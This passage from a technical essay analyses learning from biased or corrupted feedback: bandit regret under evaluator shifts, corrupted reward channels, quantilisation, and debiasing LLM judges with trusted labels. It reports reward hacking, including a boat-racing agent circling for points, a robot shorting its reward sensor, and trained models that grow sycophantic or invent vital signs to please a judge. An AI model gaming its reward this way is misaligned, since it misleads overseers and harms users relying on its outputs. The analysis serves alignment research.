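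3. It subtracts the estimated shift and compares the two groups' best candidates. If one is clearly better, the other group drops out. The shift no longer matters after that, and an ordinary linear bandit problem remains.
4. If the groups are still too close to separate, and more precision would cost more than it could save, the algorithm stops estimating. It picks whichever candidate looks best for the remaining rounds.

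The T^(2/3) rate comes from the trade-off in the last step. Let Δ be the difference in merit between the two groups' best candidates. To identify the better one, the learner must estimate the shift to within about Δ, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² informative picks. If each of these picks loses a fixed amount of merit, the total loss is also of order 1/Δ². A learner that doesn't identify the better candidate may lose Δ in every round, or ΔT in total. In the worst case, the two losses are equal at Δ = T^(−1/3), where each is of order T^(2/3).

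With unbiased scores, the learner could compare the two candidates by picking only those two. A wrong pick would add only Δ to the regret, so 1/Δ² picks would add about 1/Δ. This equals ΔT when Δ = 1/√T, which gives the usual regret of √T.

| Rounds | Unbiased scores (√T) | Shift estimated (T^(2/3)) | Shift ignored (0.10T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
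| 1,000,000,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

At a million rounds, a learner that estimates the shift has ten times the regret of one that learns from unbiased scores, but a tenth the regret of one that ignores the shift. At a thousand rounds, estimating the shift does no better than ignoring it. Over time, the learner's average regret goes to zero, without a bias floor, but halving it takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many with unbiased scores.

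The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The proven upper bound has an additional factor of (log T)^(1/3), about 2.4 at a million rounds. Every algorithm also has regret of at least T^(2/3)/(8e) on some problem, about 460 at a million rounds. The proof of this lower bound uses two worlds much like the example, in which the best two candidates always get identical average scores and the learner can find out which world it is in only by making a very poor choice.

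Many problems are easier than this. If the best candidate is unique, regret is of order log T times the larger of d/Δ_min and κ(Δ)/Δ². Here Δ_min is the gap between the best two candidates overall, Δ is the gap between the groups' best candidates, and κ(Δ) is the merit lost in estimating the shift with a variance of 1. Suppose d = 10, Δ_min = 0.05 and κ(Δ) = 1. If Δ = 0.30, then d/Δ_min is 200 and κ(Δ)/Δ² is about 11, so the bias does not increase the order of magnitude of the regret. If Δ = 0.05, then κ(Δ)/Δ² is 400, and estimating the shift is the main source of regret.

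None of these bounds depends on the size of the shift. A shift of 10 takes no more picks to estimate to a given precision than a shift of 0.10. The general bias term 2εT, by contrast, grows in proportion to the bias.

### How hard the shift is to identify

The full worst-case rate is κ^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. The constant κ is the number of picks needed to estimate the shift with a variance of 1, using the most informative mix of candidates. It equals 1 in the example because a blank paper measures the shift directly. It is larger when candidates' features closely track their group.

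Suppose there is one feature, with values from 1 to 3 in group +1 and from −3 to −1 in group −1. If group +1 scores highly, the reason could be either the feature or the shift. The learner can separate them by comparing members of the same group. With a feature weight of w, candidates at 1 and 3 have average scores of w + ω and 3w + ω, so

ω = 1.5 × (score at 1) − 0.5 × (score at 3).

This formula magnifies the noise, and κ is (1.5 + 0.5)² = 4 with the best division of picks. If the values in group +1 run only from 2 to 3, and those in group −1 from −3 to −2, the multipliers become 3 and −2, and κ rises to (3 + 2)² = 25. The figure of 10,000 for a million rounds then becomes about 29,000. If everyone in group +1 had a value of 3 and everyone in group −1 had −3, no formula could separate the shift from the feature. Problems with a single feature allow regret of order √T for other reasons,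 but κ has the same meaning when there are more features.

Partial monitoring is a more general theory of decisions in which the feedback can differ from the reward. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives the condition that a learner needs in linear problems. For any two actions that could each be the best, some weighted sum of average observations must equal the difference between their rewards. The formula with the blank paper is such a sum, and none exists without the blank paper.

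*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) proves, for finite sets of actions, that worst-case regret is at least linear when the condition fails. When it holds, the rate is T^(2/3) or better, and it improves to √T if the learner can get the information from nearly optimal actions. Kirschner and colleagues analyse an algorithm that nearly achieves the best rate in every case. It weighs an action's estimated loss against the information it would provide, so it picks a blank paper when the information justifies the loss.

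### When the bias depends on past choices

The learner's own choices can also change the evaluator's bias. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* models a hiring committee whose members prefer people like themselves. Everyone the committee hires joins it, so hiring from one group raises that group's later scores and lowers every other group's.

Each group has a fixed true average merit μ, and its average score is μ × f(s), where s is the group's current share of the committee. The function f never decreases as s grows and is the same for every group, but the learner isn't given f.

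UCB, a standard algorithm, picks the option with the highest average score plus a margin for uncertainty. Suppose f(s) = s, group A has a merit of 0.9 and 10 founding members, and group B has a merit of 0.8 and about two million founding members. A's first scores average about 0.000004, while B's average almost 0.8. UCB then loses an average of at least 0.098 per round over any run of 16,207 rounds or more. Over a million rounds, it loses at least 98,000, compared with 100,000 for always picking B.

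This starting point is extreme, but UCB can also fail from a modest one. A run of unlucky early scores can give the worse group a large share, which then keeps its scores high. In simulations of 20,000 rounds, UCB and two other standard algorithms sometimes picked the worse group in most rounds, even when the committee initially favoured the better one.

If f were known, the learner could divide each score by f(s), but this would also magnify the noise. For a group with 1% of the committee and f(s) = s, the division would multiply the noise's standard deviation by 100.

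The paper's algorithm instead picks the groups in turn and drops a group when its average score falls clearly behind. Picking the remaining groups equally often makes their shares nearly equal, so f multiplies each group's merit by nearly the same number. If A and B start with 10 and 100 members and f(s) = s, their first scores average 0.08 and 0.73. After 10,000 picks each, the averages are 0.448 and 0.402, and A is correctly ahead.

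With K groups, the algorithm's regret is at most of order √(KT log T), multiplied by a factor that depends on f. This is better than T^(2/3) because the learner doesn't have to pick options already identified as poor. The extra factor can be large, though. With ten groups and f(s) = s, equal shares divide every merit by ten, so a gap of 0.10 appears as 0.01 and takes about 100 times as many picks to detect. A lower bound shows that most of this extra regret is unavoidable when the gaps are of similar size, even for an algorithm that is given f exactly.

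The guarantee also requires the learner to know T in advance, and T must be large relative to the initial imbalance and the steepness of f. Over a million rounds, the example that defeats UCB would also defeat this algorithm. The algorithm picks each group only a few thousand times in its first phase, far too few to offset a head start of two million, so it would drop A at the end of that phase. In simulations, the algorithm failed once the initial imbalance or the steepness was large enough, though it tolerated more of either in longer runs.

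### Whether an AI overseer's bias has a known form

Suppose an AI judge favours answers from its own model family. Developers know which model wrote each answer, so they know the groups. They can also estimate the shift in the judge's scores by having it grade deliberately poor answers that no user sees, which mostly replaces the harm of giving users poor answers with the expense of grading. Subtracting the shift would then resemble the agreement penalty for language models. However, developers may not know whether the judge adds the same amount to every answer in a group.

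Suppose the examiner's favouritism in the earlier example is proportional to merit. The examiner multiplies A's merit by about 0.82 and B's by about 1.22, which gives the same scores of 0.45 and 0.55, but a blank paper now scores zero. The learner concludes that there is no shift, settles on B and loses 0.10 per round, in addition to what it lost by submitting blank papers.

A mistake about the variable has the same effect. Suppose the examiner actually rewards confident writing, and B writes confidently but A doesn't. A blank paper contains no writing, so it again scores zero and the estimated shift is zero. This is a realistic problem for AI judges, because a judge that favours polished answers from its own model family may not favour nonsense from that family. Very poor answers are useful because developers know their merit, but they may reveal little about the judge's bias on good ones.

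A slightly wrong correction brings back the general bias term 2εT. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives a term of the same form for learners that use a language model to interpret written feedback. If the corrected scores are off by 0.01, this can add 20,000 to the regret over a million rounds. Ignoring constants, that is twice the T^(2/3) regret from estimating the shift, and the bias term becomes the larger of the two after 125,000 rounds.

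The method for affinity bias would suit a judge that developers keep retraining on answers it has approved, if the judge's bias depends only on how often each style has appeared. If the judge also has a permanent preference that multiplies B's scores by 1.2, then once the shares are equal, B's merit of 0.8 counts as 0.96 against A's 0.9. The algorithm therefore drops A and loses 0.10 per round from then on. The model also weights the entire history equally. The paper leaves open the case where only recent choices count, which seems closer to a judge retrained on recent data.

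Developers who are unsure which variable the bias depends on could allow for several at once, with a separate unknown shift for each of length, confidence and agreement. This fits the framework of Kirschner and colleagues as long as the answers vary enough to separate the shifts from one another and from merit. But if the bias can be any weighted sum of the same features that determine merit, such as a fixed bonus for each source cited, the scores can't separate bias from merit, however varied the answers are. Developers then need information other than the judge's scores.

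## Corrupted reward channels: what a second source of information can do

When developers can't separate bias from merit using a judge's scores, they need another source of information, but only some sources will help. The clearest account of what such a source must provide comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between states, such as the rooms of a house, and receives a reward in each. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that observe a different reward from the one their designers care about.

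In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It got a high score but lost every race. In another, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

### True reward and observed reward

The formal model is a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities that determine where each action leads. Every state s has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function Cₛ, and the agent sees only

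observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s).

Cₛ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works. The true reward corresponds to the true loss with the sign reversed, the observed reward to the judged loss, and the difference between them is the bias.

Everitt and his co-authors measure regret in true reward. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so they consider the worst case over a class of possible environments.

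### Why feedback can't reveal its own bias

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes, and consider two worlds that produce the same observations.

| | Observed reward | True reward in world 1 | True reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In world 1 the shower reward is false, and in world 2 the baking reward is false. The robot sees the same thing in both worlds, so it spends the same fraction p of its time in the shower. Its regret per step is 0.9p in world 1 and 0.9(1 − p) in world 2. These add up to 0.9, so in at least one of the worlds its regret is at least 0.45 per step, half of the worst possible regret.

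The general proof constructs such a partner for every world. The partner replaces each true reward r with 1 − r, and its corruption function first reverses this change and then applies the original corruption. The observed rewards are therefore identical, so any policy behaves the same way in both worlds. If the policy collects a total true reward of G over T steps in the first world, it collects T − G in the partner.

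Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The highest total in the partner is then T − m. The policy's two regrets are

M − G and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the worst possible regret in the first world, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem. If any reward and any corruption are possible, every policy has at least half the worst possible regret in some world, however it explores or reasons.

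Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the theorem allows observed rewards to have no connection with true ones. But a similar problem remains under a much narrower assumption. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study AI judges that compare pairs of answers. Each answer has a quality θ and a known feature x, such as 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and the judge adds a fixed bonus c for the feature. Apart from an effect of the order in which the judge sees the answers, the log-odds that it prefers answer A to answer B are

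θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B).

If we add kx to every answer's quality and subtract k from the bonus, the changes cancel, so every comparison keeps the same probability for any k.

For example, suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 62% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.5. The judge could be unbiased and the elaborate answer better by 0.5, or the elaborate answer could be worse by 0.5 and the judge could be adding a bonus of 1.0 for elaboration. No further comparisons between different answers can settle which is true, unless something else is known about their quality.

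Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges. They changed the estimated bonus, refitted the qualities and measured how much worse the model fitted the data. The fit did not worsen in any set, including sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Methods that "debias" a judge from comparisons alone therefore depend on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature. When Xu's team made this assumption true by construction, correcting five inexpensive judges for elaboration raised the share of the five best answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points. In SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores, longer summaries tend to score better, and correcting for length lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

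### When only a few states are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption is rare, with at most q corrupt states, and that designers may have made some other states safe. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, and many of the states that aren't guaranteed safe have high true rewards.

They consider one agent that maximises observed reward and another that knows some states may be corrupt, starts with a probability for each possible environment, and maximises expected true reward. If n states might be corrupt and only two are, either agent can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n, nearly the maximum.

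Suppose there are 100 such states, with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that shows 1.00. In one possible world, that state's true reward is 0.01, and the state that shows 0.01 has a true reward of 1.00. Only two states are corrupt, but the agent loses 0.99 per step forever. Returning to either state gives the same observation, so more exploration doesn't help.

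This is a worst-case result. The agent that allows for corruption does as well as possible on average according to its own initial probabilities, and it may consider such a swap extremely unlikely. The worst case still matters because, in the examples, the states with false rewards are exactly the ones that a reward-seeking agent prefers.

Everitt's group also considered assuming that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small ε, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. In the shower example the error can be as large as 1, and with ε = 1 the general bias term 2εT is twice the largest possible regret. Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. If one state in 10,000 is corrupt, the agent can still spend nearly all its time there, much as trained debaters can steer arguments to the few questions that people get wrong.

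### Observing a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if its sensor fails there, it has no other information to check the sensor against. Feedback is "decoupled" if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. For instance, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

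With decoupled feedback, an agent in a corrupt state may receive false information about any state's reward. In a non-corrupt state, it receives either correct information or none.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, at most one of which is corrupt, whose rewards are each 0 or 1. Suppose the agent observes both rewards from each state, and both times it sees 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

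An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1) if neither state is corrupt, (0, 0) if the second is, or (1, 1) if the first is. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), so it can't learn the true rewards. In this tiny example it would still choose well, because the second state is at least as good as the first in all three cases.

If the two observation points had disagreed, the decoupled agent would not have known which to believe. By the general theorem, an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a point known to be safe or from more than 2q points, where q is the maximum number of points that give a false reward. With q = 2, five points are enough, because at least three of them agree on the true reward.

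Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can use a standard algorithm whose regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. Exploration adds a fixed amount of regret, so average regret goes to zero and there is no bias floor. The same holds for the agent that was misled by two corrupt states, if it receives decoupled feedback that meets this condition. The guarantee is of little use for estimating practical learning times. With 25 states, four actions and at most five expected steps between any two states, the proof's upper bound on exploration time is about 330 billion steps.

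Whether a source meets the condition depends on where its information is available. Stories about human behaviour can describe almost any state and are available in many places. A supervisor's careful evaluation can reach the agent in a laboratory where designers have secured the sensors. Watching what people do is less reliable. In one example, a robot misreads a person's actions in the only one of two rooms that provides evidence about which room the person prefers. The robot wrongly concludes that the person prefers that room and stays there.

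The theorem doesn't cover a person who makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a rater overrates flattering answers by 0.15. The robot will get the same wrong grade whether it asks this rater from the kitchen, the hall or the laboratory, so a majority vote would also be wrong. In the model, every observation point would be corrupt, so no point would be safe and no vote could include enough uncorrupted points.

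Everitt and colleagues accept that, even with decoupled feedback, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Their assumption suits sensor faults, and they say that human misjudgments probably need a different analysis. A second source that reports from another place must also err differently from the first.

Extra observations without this property can still speed up learning. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* that agents have lower regret when they also see what would have happened in other states. But their model assumes these observations are uncorrupted, so the extra observations help with noise rather than bias.

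### Optimising less

If no second source is available, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does this by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the one that looks best. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

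Suppose q of n states may be corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have rewards of δ or more. The agent then chooses among at least (1 − δ)n states. In the worst case, q of these have a true reward of zero and the rest have δ, so its expected true reward per step is at least

δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).

A higher threshold raises the reward from honest states but leaves fewer of them to choose from. The best balance is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits average regret to

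1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

With one corrupt state in 1,000, δ is about 0.97. The agent chooses among at least 32 states, so it picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its average regret is at most 0.06. With one corrupt state in 25, the limit on average regret is 0.36. These are bias floors that more training doesn't reduce, but they are far below the near-maximal regret of an agent that always takes the highest reward.

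Everitt's team tested this in a grid with 25 states. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning and its softmax variant are standard learning methods with some randomness in their actions.

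| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning looked successful, with an average observed reward of about 0.92. Quantilisation did much better on true reward, but its results varied widely between runs. The experiment doesn't test the bound, because the theorem requires high rewards to be common and most tiles are worth only 0.1. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, the quantilising agent did far worse than the 0.45 it would get by choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile.

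If many actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, an agent that picks actions at random will usually end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent instead chooses between the states with equal probability, however many actions lead to each.

The method also depends on few of the high rewards being false. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a slightly lower threshold would admit many honest ways to win. Sycophancy may be harder to avoid. If 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and a judge ranks all of them above the rest, an answer chosen at random from the top 10% will always be flattering. An answer chosen from the top 40% will still be flattering half the time, and the lower threshold also admits lower-quality answers.

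### Combining a biased judge with trusted labels

Most recent work uses the equivalent of a safe observation point. Developers obtain a few trusted labels, such as careful expert reviews, and use a cheap judge for everything else. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) analyses a learner that sees a surrogate signal after every action and can request the true outcome in B of T rounds.

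Let ρ be the probability that the learner checks an answer. If it doesn't check, it uses the judge's grade. If it does, it uses

judge's grade + (trusted grade − judge's grade)/ρ.

Suppose the judge gives a flattering answer a loss of 0.25, its true loss is 0.40, and ρ is 0.1. The learner records 0.25 nine times out of ten and 0.25 + 0.15/0.1 = 1.75 the rest of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.40, the true loss. The correction replaces a bias of −0.15 with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.45 and averages out.

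The formula stays unbiased if any other prediction takes the place of the judge's grade, however poor it is. Lee and Kosorok use a prediction that the learner keeps improving. With K actions and N policies, their algorithm's regret against the best of those policies is of order

√(KT log N) × (1 + √(T/B)),

up to logarithmic factors. The table gives this bound for two actions, two policies and a million rounds, ignoring constants and those factors. Always flattering would lose 100,000.

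| Trusted labels (B) | Share of rounds | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | about 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 38,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 119,000 |

If B stays fixed while training continues, the bound grows in proportion to T again. For the bound to guarantee that average regret goes to zero, the number of labels has to keep increasing, but their share of all rounds can shrink. For example, if B grows as √T, the bound grows as T^(3/4), which is slower than T. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the factor of √(T/B) in general, up to logarithmic factors.

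This guarantee would be the same if the judge's grades were useless, but in practice an accurate judge makes the corrections smaller and less noisy. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) expresses this through the rate ν at which AI and human preferences disagree. For a given set of policies and n human labels, the error is of order √(ν/n) instead of √(1/n). If AI and human preferences disagree on 4% of comparisons, the error is a fifth as large, a reduction that would otherwise take 25 times as many human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a judge plus a human-labelled calibration set can give more precise estimates than human labels alone, though only for some combinations of error rates.

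A judge can also help by indicating which trusted labels would be informative. In an artificial example by Lee and Kosorok, the outcome identifies the better action only in rare rounds, which the judge's signal flags. A learner that sees the signal before deciding whether to request a label has a regret of at most 0.5. If it must decide before seeing the signal, its worst-case regret over T rounds with B labels is at least T/(8B), which is 125 for a million rounds and 1,000 labels.

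Trusted information can take forms other than grades, such as knowing that two answers are equally good. Xu and colleagues had judges compare terse and elaborate versions of the same content, which were equal in quality by construction. After allowing for the order of presentation, any consistent preference must come from the bonus for elaboration. In the earlier example, if the judge prefers the elaborate version 73% of the time, the bonus is 1.0, so the elaborate answer that won 62% of its comparisons was the worse one. The blank paper reveals an examiner's bias towards a group in a similar way. The method works only if the bonus has the assumed form and elaboration adds no real value.

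They also tested a simpler use of trusted labels, deciding whether to apply a correction at all. The rule applies the correction only if the corrected judge agrees with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the original judge does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, it never enabled a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions at each label budget. Those decisions came from only 60 independent sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule enabled a helpful correction only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40.

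### Which outputs to label

Trusted labels help most if they cover the outputs that the judge overrates, and these may be rare before training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider developers who label some outputs, correct the judge, and then train a model on the corrected scores. They measure regret by true reward minus the usual charge for moving away from the base model, and prove that it is at most

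(β/2) × coverage × variance,

where β is the strength of optimisation. The variance is that of the corrected judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution. Coverage is the largest factor by which any output is more common under the possible trained models than in that distribution. If training makes an output 100 times as common as it was among the labelled ones, coverage is at least 100, and a small average error no longer guarantees much.

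The proposed solution, envelope sampling, starts from the outputs a model would produce if developers trained it on the uncorrected judge, and gives extra weight to the less likely ones. The labels therefore concentrate on behavior the model would learn from that judge.

In a test of sycophancy, a 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. It agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising for a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, because nearly all the labels were on correct answers. With 256 envelope samples, it fell to 2.1%. Covering all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope samples but more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

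This test was simpler than real training because the model could give only two answers to each question, and Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the effect of optimisation exactly. They also trained a model to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded complete records and therefore overrated notes with invented vital signs. They used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions. After training, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight were ordinary notes, but fell to 1.0% when they were envelope samples. Another AI model supplied the reference labels instead of physicians, so the result depends on the accuracy of its labels.

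Choosing informative comparisons can create an average bias that was absent during calibration. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 0.10 on technical questions and underrates them by 0.10 on casual ones. In a calibration set with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. If a learner then finds technical questions more informative and uses them for 80% of its comparisons, the average error becomes +0.06.

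In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate human preferences and the judge's deviations from them together. Their method favours comparisons that remain informative about human preferences after allowing for the judge's bias. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it reduced an estimate of the policy's regret by 29.1% across 17 judges, relative to a method that ignored how much information is lost in allowing for bias. The method requires a good description of how judges deviate, learned from earlier human labels, and Du and colleagues show that errors in this description can make it perform worse than the other method.

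### Knowing where the judge is unreliable

Developers sometimes know which questions a judge handles badly without knowing the right answers. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, presents a theorem that this knowledge is enough to determine which of two worlds is real. The proposed method collects the judge's comparisons on the flagged questions and takes a majority vote.

The proof is wrong because the judge's votes have the same distribution in two possible worlds. In the first, answer A is better and the judge prefers the better answer 60% of the time. In the second, answer B is better and the judge prefers the better answer 40% of the time. The judge prefers A 60% of the time in both worlds, so no number of votes can show which answer is better.

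Knowing where the judge fails is still useful for deciding which questions get trusted labels. If the judge is unreliable on 5% of questions, only about 100 of 2,000 randomly placed labels will fall on those questions. If those questions are reliably flagged, all 2,000 labels can be used on them.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, try to learn where each of several evaluators is reliable, using occasional checks against the truth. Their proof that such checks are necessary also fails. It relies on two worlds that a learner could tell apart, because all the evaluators agree in one and a minority dissents in the other. The no-free-lunch theorem supports the broader conclusion that some assumption or outside information is necessary. Even with checks, their algorithm's regret bound has a term proportional to T, because an evaluator counts as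 reliable if its bias is below a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 can add on the order of 10,000 to regret over a million rounds.

If the trusted labels are themselves biased, correcting the judge's grades with them gives unbiased estimates of the labels, not of the truth. Experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that the labels should at least come from people who haven't seen the judge's grade.
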